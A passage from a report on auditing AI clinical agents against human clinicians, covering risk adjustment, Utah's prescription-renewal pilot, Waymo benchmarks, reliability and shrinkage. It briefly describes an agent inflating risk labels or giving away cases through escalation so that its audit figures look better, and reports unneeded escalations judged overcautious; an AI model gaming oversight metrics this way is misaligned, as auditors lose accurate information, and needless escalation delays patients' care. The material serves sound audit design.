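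Features recorded after a decision can distort the comparison, because they may be results of the decision. A clinician who has decided to refer a patient may write "suspected cancer" in the notes to justify the referral, and an agent can do the same with a risk label. If the agent marks 100 of its low-risk patients as high-risk when it refers them, the expected count rises by 25 and the ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.04, even though its referral decisions have not changed. The auditor should therefore use only features fixed before the agent decides and, where possible, take them from someone other than the agent.

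Some of the agent's cases may have no human counterpart. An agent that works through the night for people without a doctor will see kinds of patient that no clinic in the baseline has seen. A logistic regression can estimate a probability for these patients only by extrapolating from others. The auditor should limit the ratio to the kinds of patient that both the agent and the clinicians see, report how many cases this excludes, and ask clinicians to decide a sample of the excluded cases.

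### Giving both sides the same cases

Having clinicians decide the same cases as the agent removes the case-mix problem. If they decide all 1,000 of the agent's cases, the auditor can count their referrals instead of predicting them. An unrecorded symptom no longer biases the comparison, provided that the clinicians and the agent can both see it or neither can. A few hundred cases may be enough if the auditor draws them at random within each risk level and weights the results to match the full set.

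Judging a case from a transcript is less realistic than seeing the patient. A clinician who reads a transcript can't examine the patient, notice that he is short of breath, or ask a question the agent forgot, and no one is harmed if the clinician is careless. The agent also shaped the case by choosing the questions. If it never asked about bleeding, the clinician and the agent may agree on a renewal that neither would have approved after a better interview.

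An auditor can recover some of this by having clinicians re-interview a random sample of the agent's patients before seeing what the agent wrote. If clinicians disagree with the agent only after the new interview, that suggests the difference comes from the questions the agent asked, while disagreement based on the transcript suggests it comes from how the agent used the answers. Neither design shows what would have happened to a patient under the other decision. The report returns to this problem when it asks whether an agent's judgment is better.

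### How an agent ends up with unusual patients

Agents rarely get a random sample of a clinic's cases. Doctronic's procedure in Utah, described in its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, filters patients several times before the agent decides anything. A patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. If the agent can't match the photograph to the patient, it turns them away and gives them an email address for technical support. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

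The list of eligible drugs filters the cases again. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the agent never handles many of the harder renewals in a doctor's queue. The list also changes. In May 2026 the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring the agent to ask about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners and refer any worrying answer to a doctor. A change like that would raise the agent's escalation rate even if its judgment stayed the same, so an auditor shouldn't pool cases from before and after it.

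Patients also choose whether to use the service, and the office acknowledges "an unknown self-selection bias in users". The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These people have an obvious reason to use the service, and their illnesses may have gone unmonitored for longer than those of a clinic's regular patients. But people who are comfortable with an online service may be younger and healthier.

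Escalation is the filter on its caseload that the agent controls. Suppose an agent and a group of clinicians have identical judgment and each start with 500 low-risk and 500 high-risk patients. The agent passes 300 of its high-risk patients to the clinicians. It refers 85 of the 700 it keeps, or 12.1%. The clinicians now have 1,300 patients and refer 265 of them, or 20.4%. Escalation alone has created a gap of about eight points between their referral rates.

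Risk adjustment would not fully remove this gap, because the label "high-risk" doesn't capture everything that matters. The agent would pass on the most worrying patients in the high-risk group, and those it kept would be milder than typical high-risk patients. It is safer to count every patient who reaches the agent and treat escalation as one of its possible decisions, so that it can't improve its figures by giving cases away.

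### What the Utah pilot measured

Doctronic's pilot comes close to a same-case comparison with real patients. In its first phase, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the five-month results, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those renewals, and at least one of two doctors accepted 97% of them.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in most of the remaining 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that a renewal was safe, and hadn't concluded that the drug was wrong. The agent lacks this information. The 97% is also based on the information the agent had gathered, so it doesn't measure how often a doctor with the full record would have refused.

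The results for escalated cases allow a fuller comparison. If physicians would have renewed the 31% of escalated prescriptions where they thought the agent overcautious, then out of every 1,000 requests:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not yet renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Agent escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

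The agent recommended 720 renewals where the physicians would have approved about 742, so its O/E is 0.97. The ratio is close to 1 because the agent's excess renewals and excess escalations nearly cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would find almost nothing to investigate, even though the agent and the first physician disagreed on 152 requests, or about 15%. The two kinds of error also differ in severity, since an unneeded escalation delays a prescription while an unsafe renewal can injure someone.

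Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and gives only percentages, so a reader can't tell how much chance could have affected them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle also said that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so some patients made more than one request.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. That is the right comparison, but it would be more convincing if outside doctors had reviewed the cases without seeing the agent's recommendation. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which was not planned at launch.

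### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, before these results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The board argued that each refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

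The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that the agent had to escalate complex cases, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It invited the board to examine the rates of agreement and escalation as they came in.

This answers the worry about patients in the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has enough information to work alone later. On that question, the office noted in a memo two weeks later that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can refill some prescriptions from the dispensing history alone. Requiring full records would therefore hold the agent to a standard that several human services don't meet.

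The pharmacist is a weak comparison, though. In Utah, a pharmacist's emergency refill is a stopgap that covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Doctronic's agent can renew for up to 90 days, which is closer to a judgment that the treatment should continue. The office acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. As a compromise, it requires Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and to ask those who decline for a reason. An auditor could then compare the agent's decisions with and without the records, though patients who decline may differ from those who accept.

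The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, joined the dispute in June, arguing that agreement rates alone can't establish that the agent is safe across the patients and situations it would meet. It urged the board to oppose any move to renewals without a doctor's prior approval until there was independent evidence of safety.

The rules for that move are unclear. The agreement requires doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, to review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then to check 5–10% each month. But Fortune (2026) reported a threshold of 250 renewals for each category of medication, and Fierce Healthcare described a 10% sample in the second phase. The difference in thresholds matters because 250 patients across 192 drugs averages barely more than one patient per drug,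 while 250 renewals in each category would at least test the agent on every broad type of treatment.

About three months after the pilot's launch, the office said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet. At seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's AI pilots. By then Utah had added others, including one that issues first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A baseline built from renewals would be of little use for that agent, because its patients have no earlier prescription from a doctor to continue.

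### Waymo's human benchmarks

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers raises the same problem, and there is far more data on it. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in several American cities and spend much of their time on busy streets, where people crash more often per mile than elsewhere, so a national average for human drivers would be the wrong benchmark.

An expected count corrects for this too, with miles in place of patients. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one per million in its suburbs. If a company's cars drive nine million miles in the centre and one million in the suburbs, human drivers would be expected to have 37 crashes over the same miles. If the company's cars have 25, the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 0.68. Someone who used a simple average of the two human rates, 2.5 per million miles, would expect 25 crashes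 and conclude that the cars were no safer than people.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, matched the human benchmarks to Waymo's driving by vehicle type, road type and location. Over 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected from the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo publishes updated totals.

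Even after matching for place and road, the two sets of records differ in how completely crashes are reported. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, while many human drivers never report minor ones to the police. The researchers therefore raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, so the result depends partly on how well they estimate how many go unreported. A clinical audit would have the same problem if an agent logged every referral and busy clinicians forgot to log some of theirs.

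Unlike referrals and renewals, crashes are outcomes rather than decisions, so Waymo's figures show how often its cars crash but not whether they brake, yield or change lanes as a person would. A car could drive very differently from people and still have an excellent record. To compare decisions, researchers would have to put human drivers and the car in the same traffic and see, for example, whether each pulls out into a gap or waits.

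## How many decisions does it take before a deviation is real?

After risk adjustment, the referring agent has made 130 referrals where its human peers would have made 100. An agent that decided exactly like the average peer would make at least that many less than one time in a thousand. A patient whose probability of referral is p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the count, so the 800 low-risk patients add 38 and the 200 high-risk patients add 42. The total variance is 80, which gives a standard error of 8.9 and puts 130 about 3.4 standard errors above 100.

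But human clinicians also differ from one another. If many of them refer 30% more than expected, the agent's deviation is real but ordinary. The auditor therefore has to separate lasting differences between clinicians from chance. Most attempts to do this in medicine were limited by having too few patients per doctor.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the differences between measured profiles that reflects real differences and not chance. It depends on the number of cases per doctor, n, and on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here means the share of the variation in patients' results that comes from which doctor they have. The Spearman-Brown formula combines the two:

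R = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

A doctor's habits affect all n patients, so they remain when an analyst averages the results, while differences among the patients partly cancel out. Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about an individual doctor.

In *The Unreliability of Individual Physician “Report Cards”*, Hofer, Hayward and colleagues (1999) calculated the reliability of profiles for 232 physicians and their 3,642 patients with type 2 diabetes. The physicians worked at a large health maintenance organisation, a university teaching clinic and a group of private practices. The profiles covered hospital admissions, clinic visits, laboratory use and blood sugar control. After the researchers adjusted for case mix, differences between physicians accounted for 4% or less of the variance in every measure.

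With an ICC of 0.04 and the study's average of 16 patients per physician, R is 0.64 / 1.6, or 0.40, so more than half of the variation between such profiles is noise. Reaching 0.80 takes 96 patients. At the HMO, the median primary care physician had 29 patients with diabetes and none had more than 85, so even the physician with the most patients would have had a profile with an R just below 0.80.

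| ICC | Reliability with 16 patients | Reliability with 100 patients | Patients needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 396 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 96 |
| 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 13 |

The bottom row shows the most favourable figure Hofer and colleagues found in earlier research, which was for a score of how well doctors managed the heart drug digoxin. Narrow decisions like this can depend much more on the doctor than admissions or blood sugar do. But doctors who did well on one such guideline did no better on the others, so averaging the scores into one overall score would have made the differences disappear again.

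Ordinary profiles exaggerated the differences between doctors. Using these profiles, the researchers estimated that the HMO could save $113 a year in laboratory costs per diabetic patient if doctors at the 90th percentile of spending practised like those at the 10th. After they adjusted for reliability, the estimate fell to about $40.

The profiles were also easy to manipulate. The researchers took the 10% of HMO physicians whose patients had the worst blood sugar results in 1991 and simulated what would happen if each dropped the one to three patients with the highest levels and replaced them with average patients. Most of these physicians then had better-than-average profiles for 1992. Detailed case-mix adjustment couldn't prevent this, because a patient's blood sugar in one year predicted the next year's level better than the adjustment variables did.

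About half of that improvement would have happened without dropping anyone. Physicians with the worst results in one year have usually had bad luck as well as bad habits, so their results tend to improve the next year anyway. Similarly, a developer who retrains an agent after one alarming month will probably see better results the next month even if the retraining did nothing.

### What happened when insurers ranked doctors anyway

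American insurers used profiles like these to decide which physicians would cost patients less to see. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) tested the practice with two years of claims from four Massachusetts health plans and found that 59% of physicians had cost profiles with a reliability below 0.70. If an insurer labelled the cheapest quarter of physicians in each specialty "lower cost", it would put an estimated 22% of physicians in the wrong group.

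Median reliability ranged from 0.05 in vascular surgery to 0.79 in gastroenterology. The number of cases explains only part of this variation. In a companion study, *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles* (Adams, McGlynn and colleagues, 2010), the median vascular surgeon had 100 episodes of care. But the cost of an episode averaged $3,223 with a standard deviation of $14,119, so a few expensive patients could change a surgeon's whole cost profile.

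The companion study also compared a percentile rule with a significance test for identifying high-cost physicians. The percentile rule labelled the top quarter of 8,689 physicians high-cost, but 1,154 of those 2,184 physicians did not differ significantly from the average for their specialty. The two methods put 29.5% of physicians in different categories. A percentile rule would also label a quarter of physicians high-cost even if they all practised identically. A regulator who investigated the most unusual tenth of agents every year would have the same problem.

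### Shrinkage

An auditor can correct a noisy profile by pulling it towards the peer average. Suppose the peers' true O/E ratios average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that about two-thirds of peers lie between 0.75 and 1.25. Before seeing a new peer's decisions, the auditor's best guess for that peer is 1, with variance 0.25². The measured ratio is a separate piece of evidence with its own sampling variance. If both are roughly normal, the best estimate weights each in proportion to 1 / variance, and rearranging gives

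estimate = w × measured ratio + (1 − w) × peer average

w = between-peer variance / (between-peer variance + sampling variance)

The weight w is the same quantity as reliability. When a profile averages n similar cases, the Spearman-Brown formula produces exactly this fraction.

At 1,000 cases, the standard error of the ratio is 8.9 / 100, or about 0.09. The weight is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.008), or 0.89, so a measured ratio of 1.3 shrinks to 1.27. At 50 cases with the same mix of patients, the peers would have made 5 referrals, give or take 2, and the standard error is 0.4. If the decision-maker refers 8, the measured ratio is 1.6, but the weight is only 0.28, so the estimate shrinks to 1.17. A reliability of 0.80 takes about 510 cases, far more than the diabetes profiles needed, because a single yes-or-no referral decision carries very little information about the person who made it.

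The auditor has to estimate the 0.25 from the peers' records. The spread of their measured ratios is too large to use directly because it includes chance variation. If each peer had 50 cases, the measured ratios would have a standard deviation of about 0.47, which is a variance of about 0.22. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.16 leaves about 0.06, whose square root is the true spread of about 0.25.

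### What counts as an outlier

The ratio of 1.3 at 1,000 cases is more than three standard errors from expectation, yet only 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 standard deviations from the average peer. Whether it counts as an outlier depends on the rule. Jones and Spiegelhalter (2011), in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, compare three rules that analysts often confuse:

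| What the rule asks | Answer for 130 referrals against 100 |
|---|---|
| Could an exactly average peer have had this result by luck? | Hardly ever (3.4 standard errors) |
| Could a peer from the ordinary range have had it? | Yes, about one peer in eight would measure this high |
| Does the true ratio lie beyond a stated limit, such as the top tenth of peers? | Probably not (26% chance) |

A large provider can easily fail the average-peer test without being unusual. Jones and Spiegelhalter favour the ordinary-range test for finding outliers, because risk adjustment is never perfect and some of the spread among providers comes from differences in patients and circumstances that the model doesn't account for. They warn against the common practice of using the average as the limit in the last rule. In the example, the auditor can be 99.9% sure that the true ratio is above 1, but roughly half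 of all peers are also above 1.

A funnel plot shows these limits on a graph. Each decision-maker is a dot, with the ratio on the vertical axis and the expected count on the horizontal axis. The limits are wide on the left, where counts are small, and narrow towards the right. For the referral example, the 95% limits are roughly:

| Cases | Expected referrals | Limits allowing for chance only | Limits allowing for chance and ordinary differences between peers |
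|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.22 to 1.78 | 0.08 to 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.82 to 1.18 | 0.48 to 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.51 to 1.49 |

An observed ratio of 1.3 becomes distinguishable from 1 at around 350 cases. More cases would never make it an outlier among these peers, because they would only establish more firmly that the agent refers 30% more than average, as some clinicians do. With enough data, the chance-only funnel flags differences too small to matter, such as a ratio of 1.07 at 10,000 cases.

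In real data, the choice of funnel can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Jones and Spiegelhalter plotted rates of the gut infection *C. difficile* for 163 English hospital trusts, with only crude risk adjustment. Many trusts fell outside the chance-only limits, but almost all fell inside the wider ones. In data on heart surgery deaths at 37 New York hospitals, which the state had carefully adjusted for risk, the two funnels were nearly the same width. The drawback of the wide funnel is that it treats existing differences among peers as normal, including those due to bad practice.

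### Many tests and hard thresholds

An auditor who runs many tests will find outliers by chance. Doctronic's agent can renew 192 drugs. If it decided exactly like an average physician on all of them and an auditor tested each drug at the 5% level, about ten drugs would look suspicious. False alarms also accumulate, more slowly, if the auditor tests one overall ratio every month. After 14 months, an auditor testing the same average agent is more likely than not to have had at least one.

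One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the 192 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 / 192, the second with twice that, and so on, then flags every drug up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Some statisticians have argued that shrinkage makes such corrections unnecessary. Jones and Spiegelhalter agree when an analyst only describes each provider's rate, but not when the analyst names particular providers as unusual.

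Any threshold also trades missed problems against false alarms. Shahian and Normand (2015) write in *What is a performance outlier?* that there is "no one correct answer" to how certain an analyst should be. In Utah, Legion's psychiatric agent must agree with a physician on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. An agent with a true agreement rate of 99% would fail this test about one time in nine, and one with a true rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight. I think a sample of 250 is reasonable for a first stage, but it can't distinguish 97% from 99% with much confidence.

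### Does shrinkage hide small, bad providers?

Suppose a small clinic refers 10 of 50 patients where its peers would have referred 5. Shrinkage reduces its ratio from 2 to 1.28, which wouldn't worry many people. If the clinic really does refer twice as many patients as it should, shrinkage has hidden most of the problem. This effect is strongest for the providers with the least data.

Supporters reply that most small providers with alarming figures have been unlucky. Shahian and Normand say that shrunken estimates are more accurate overall and produce fewer false outliers, especially in small samples. They cite a study of major operations, which found that bypass surgery was the only one most hospitals performed often enough for an analyst to detect even a doubling of the death rate. For the other operations, the unshrunken figures were mostly noise, and publishing them would have damaged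 the reputations of some good hospitals.

Part of the dispute comes from using the wrong standard error. In 2010, Racz and Sedransk argued that models with shrinkage find too few outliers among New York's heart surgery hospitals. Jones and Spiegelhalter replied that Racz and Sedransk had tested whether each hospital was above or below average, and that in such uniform data nobody can be sure which half a hospital belongs in. The test for outliers is no weaker after shrinkage, because shrinkage reduces the deviation and its standard error by the same factor. For example, the small clinic has a 91% chance of being above average, below the usual 97.5% threshold, but the ordinary-range test puts it 2.1 standard deviations out and flags it.

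That answers the statistical complaint, but it doesn't make 1.28 a good summary of the clinic. Shrinkage reduces the average error across all providers but leaves large errors for the few that really are extreme. If missing an extreme provider could kill someone, the auditor should report the unshrunken ratio and the outlier test next to the shrunken estimate. With only ten referrals, a clinician can also read the files.

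### Repeated runs are not new cases

An agent's decisions cost very little, so an audit can avoid the small samples that undermined the diabetes profiles. A doctor can't acquire 70 more diabetic patients for an audit, but a developer can run an agent on 10,000 archived cases and reduce the standard error of its ratio to about 0.03. This works only if the cases are different, because running one case many times only shows how consistently the agent decides that case.

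Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If an evaluation has n questions and the model answers each one K times, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + run-to-run variance / K) / n

More runs per question reduce only the second term inside the brackets, while more questions reduce the whole variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Going from one run per question to two then cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds.

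Many agents will gain less than that, because they hardly vary between runs. When Chandak and colleagues put each of their medical dilemmas to 12 language models ten times, 11 of the models gave the same recommendation in every run on at least half of the cases. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models' cultural values, gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With 100 cases, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 9.1, so the 1,000 decisions carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. An analyst who treated all 1,000 as independent would report a standard error about a third of the correct size. Miller found an error of the same size in real data from a reading test that asks several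 questions about each passage.

Repeated runs can still produce high reliability figures. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, asked three models 250 questions five times each. Differences between combinations of model and question made up 83.8% of the variance, so a single run had a reliability of 0.84 and five runs had 0.96. These figures measure how well the runs estimate one model's usual answer to one question. In another analysis, which Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 repeat to 20 raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, because repeats did little to reduce the other sources of variation. Agreement between runs also applies only to the prompt and model that produced it, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out, so an auditor can't assume the figure holds after a developer rewrites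 the agent's instructions.

Lowering the agent's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, doesn't solve the problem either, because it can change the behaviour under audit. An agent that refers a borderline patient in 60% of runs may then refer that patient every time, which makes it look decisive. Miller gives an example in which lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions.

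Having people and the agent decide the same cases makes better use of a limited number. Suppose clinicians decide the agent's 1,000 cases, one clinician to a case, and refer 100 patients, while the agent refers 130. If 90 patients appear on both lists, the clinicians alone referred 10 and the agent alone referred 40. The uncertainty comes only from those 50 disagreements, so the standard error of the 30-patient difference is about 7. If the auditor treated the two totals as separate samples, it would be about 14. Miller recommends paired comparisons between models for the same reason.

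### The clinicians are often the small sample

The comparison also depends on how well the auditor has measured the variation among people, which more agent decisions can't improve. Suppose an auditor has 25 clinicians and estimates the standard deviation of their true ratios at 0.25. Even if each clinician's ratio were known exactly, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.35, so the agent's ratio of 1.3 could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5 standard deviations above average. With five clinicians and the same estimate, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.72, and the agent could be an outlier or typical.

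One unusual clinician can also distort a small panel. Shahian and Normand warn that an unusual provider in a small reference group widens the range that counts as average, which makes other outliers harder to detect. If nine clinicians' ratios average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding a tenth with a ratio of 2 raises the average to 1.1 and the standard deviation to 0.39. An agent at 1.6 then goes from 2.4 standard deviations above average to 1.3. To limit this distortion, the auditor can recalculate the spread with each clinician left out in turn, or replace the most extreme values with less extreme ones before calculating it.

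Each panel member has usually also made fewer decisions than the agent, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose each clinician has decided 50 cases, and the agent has decided so many that its ratio of 1.3 is practically exact. The true standard deviation of the clinicians' ratios is 0.25, so the agent is 1.2 standard deviations above average. But the clinicians' measured ratios have a standard deviation of 0.47, most of it chance, which makes the agent appear only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Shrinking the clinicians' ratios first overcorrects, because their standard deviation falls to 0.13 and the agent then appears 2.3 standard deviations above average.

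This happened in a study by Chandak and colleagues, who had one decision per case from each of 25 physicians and ten from each model. When they reanalysed the data with shrinkage, more models fell outside the physicians' range. They think the likely reason is that shrinkage pulled the physicians closer together, because each physician had less data. An auditor should therefore compare the agent with an estimate of how much people truly differ, including the estimate's uncertainty, rather than with people's raw or shrunken scores.

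### Is an agent a draw from the human population?

Shrinking a new GP's referral ratio towards the GP average makes sense because she trained where other GPs trained and faces similar patients and lawsuits. An auditor therefore has good reason to think she resembles them before seeing her referrals. An AI agent has a different history, and its true ratio may not come from the human distribution. It might refer three times as many patients as any human clinician would, because of a fault that no person could have. If the agent refers 8 of 50 cases and an auditor shrinks its ratio to 1.17, 72% of the weight in that estimate comes from the assumption that the agent resembles people, which is what the audit was supposed to test.

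The objection applies to estimating the agent's ratio, but not to testing whether the agent is an outlier. In the ordinary-range test, the auditor checks whether a human peer could plausibly have produced the agent's result. The auditor doesn't have to believe that the agent belongs to the human population, because that is only a hypothesis that the data can reject. The auditor should therefore use the human distribution in the test, but shouldn't use it to pull the estimate towards human practice.

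There are several ways to calculate the estimate, and their results differ considerably when the agent has decided few cases. The averages and spreads below for the other agents are invented, because nobody has measured them for referrals.

| What the auditor does | Estimate from 8 referrals in 50 cases | Estimate from 130 referrals in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Shrinks towards human peers (average 1, standard deviation 0.25) | 1.17 | 1.27 |
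| Shrinks towards other agents (average 1, standard deviation 0.5) | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| Shrinks towards other agents (average 0.8, standard deviation 0.25) | 1.02 | 1.24 |

At 1,000 cases the choice barely matters. An agent, unlike the HMO's doctors, can easily be run on more cases, so it is usually best to collect more and not shrink the estimates at all.

Pooling across models looks more principled than pooling with people, because agents plausibly resemble each other, but there are rarely enough models to measure their average and spread well. Jones and Spiegelhalter say that analysts with only a few providers should consider adjusting their shrunken estimates for the uncertainty in that average and spread. Models may also share training data, and therefore mistakes. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proves that pooling estimates from K sources with the same bias makes the result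 "confidently wrong", because the average settles on the wrong value while its stated variance shrinks in proportion to 1 / K.

Pooling can also produce a conclusion about a case that has too little evidence of its own. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied whether ending language-model evaluations early changes their results, under nine conditions. Analysed separately, six conditions supported the conclusion that stopping early made no real difference, and three were undecided. After pooling, all nine supported it. That may well be correct, but the conclusion for the three undecided conditions rests partly on data from the other six. Similarly, an audit could find no deviation in a new agent with few decisions partly because of data from older agents.

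The same danger arises with versions of one agent. Each update may change how the agent decides, and Chandak and colleagues say that their results for models apply only to the versions they tested. Discarding the old data after every update is wasteful, but pooling it with the new data can hide a bad change. If the previous version made 100 referrals where peers would have made 100, and the new one has made 8 where they would have made 5, the pooled ratio is 108 / 105, or 1.03. A similar problem arose when insurers considered profiling groups of doctors instead of individuals. Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010), in *Cost Profiles*, found that group profiles were more reliable but predicted the individual doctors' profiles poorly.

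Unlike a doctor, an agent can decide last year's cases again without remembering them, if the developer has kept them out of its training data and memory. After an update, an auditor can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 archived cases and count the decisions that changed. If the new version refers 40 patients whom the old one didn't, and doesn't refer 10 whom the old one did, the update has raised referrals by 30, with a standard error of about 7. The archive can't show how the new version would have questioned those patients, so the auditor still needs some new conversations after each update.

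## When were clinicians right to differ from their peers?

A clinician who still stands out after an auditor has allowed for case mix and chance practises differently from their peers. Researchers have argued for 50 years about when that is a bad sign. In 1973 John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn compared neighbouring parts of Vermont and found that the rate of tonsil removal ranged from 13 to 151 per 10,000 people. Differences in how often children got sore throats are very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

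Wennberg came to call such variation unwarranted, meaning that patients' illnesses, their preferences and the medical evidence couldn't explain it. Variation is warranted when patients' needs, their preferences or the clinician's skills justify it. A surgeon who has done a difficult operation 500 times has good reason to offer it to more patients than a colleague who has done it five times.

Wennberg pointed out that the right rate also depends on the kind of care. Some treatments help almost everyone who is eligible, so a doctor who gives such a treatment to only 60% of eligible patients is doing badly even if every peer does the same. When women with early breast cancer choose between removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour, the right rate for each operation is the rate at which well-informed patients would choose it. Visits to specialists depend heavily on how many specialists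 work nearby, so an area's usual rate is a poor guide to the right one.

### Patients, places and doctors' beliefs

Medicare spent $14,423 on the average enrollee in Miami in 2010 and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjusting for age, sex and race. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) measures how much of such gaps comes from the patients by following people who moved. If the gap exists because Miami's doctors order more care, someone who moves from Miami to Minneapolis should soon receive about as much care as other people in Minneapolis. If it exists because Miami's residents are sicker or want more treatment, the amount of care that person receives should stay about the same after the move.

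The researchers used Medicare claims from 1998 to 2008 and fitted a model of the form

log(care used) = patient effect + place effect + year effect + controls

The patient effect covers all of a person's lasting traits, including tastes and unrecorded illness that risk adjustment would miss. The controls account for people often moving when their health changes, but the method still assumes that these health changes don't depend on whether someone moves to an area that uses more care or less.

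Movers' use of care changed sharply in the year of the move, by about half the gap between the old area and the new one, and then levelled off. Patients accounted for 47% of the difference between areas with high and low use, and places for 53%. Suppose people in one area use twice as much care as people in another. With this split, someone who moved from the first area to the second would use about 31% less. If places explained everything, they would use 50% less.

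The patients' share ranged from 9% to 71% across types of care. It was large for preventive care and emergency visits, where patients make many of the decisions, and small for scans, tests and hospital stays. Doctors are therefore more likely to be the reason for an unusual rate of scanning than for an unusual rate of emergency visits.

Illness is hard to measure separately from practice because doctors who test more also find and record more disease, so patients in high-use areas look sicker on paper than they are. Finkelstein and colleagues used the movers again to estimate and remove this distortion. Their corrected measures suggest that health could explain about a quarter of the variation between areas, or roughly half of the patients' share. The rest of that share could be preferences or illness that the measures missed. An auditor of AI agents could run into the same distortion, since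 an agent that asks more questions will record more symptoms, which will make its extra referrals look better justified.

Places differ in their hospitals, equipment and payment as well as in their doctors' opinions. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) tried to isolate the effect of opinions by linking Medicare spending to surveys in which patients and physicians responded to written cases. Patients' wishes explained little of the regional variation in spending. How physicians' practices were organised mattered somewhat, but physicians' beliefs about treatment mattered most. The researchers estimate that beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence are associated with 35% of Medicare spending on end-of-life care and 12% of spending on heart attack patients.

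These results conflict less than they seem to, because the patients' share of 47% includes illness, whereas Cutler and colleagues asked about what patients want. But they do conflict over illness. *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014), an NBER summary of an earlier version of the survey study, describes regional differences in spending as something illness and income can't explain, while the evidence from movers suggests that illness explains a fair amount. The evidence from movers is better on this point because each person serves as their own comparison.

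These findings don't show which doctors practise well. A belief unsupported by evidence may still be correct, because many common treatments have never been tested in the relevant patients. Finkelstein and colleagues also warn that differences due to place may be efficient if, for example, an area with many heart patients has built up the staff and equipment to treat them. To find out which doctors were right, researchers had to look at patient outcomes.

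### Where more care bought nothing

Finkelstein and colleagues quote the US Congressional Budget Office's 2008 conclusion that areas with high health care spending tended to score no better on measures of quality, and sometimes scored worse. They also quote its finding that more intensive treatment seemed to help some types of patients and harm others, which means that averages can hide both benefit and harm.

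Regions differ in many ways besides their doctors, so a study of one large medical centre by Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010) is more persuasive. According to *Physician Practice Style and Patient Health Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Van Parys, 2015), the centre randomly assigned arriving patients to one of two groups of doctors, only one of which was affiliated with a prestigious medical school. That group ordered fewer tests and its care cost less, but its patients did about as well. Because assignment was random, sicker patients probably don't explain the other group's extra tests. Those tests seem to have been wasteful, unless they had benefits the study didn't measure.

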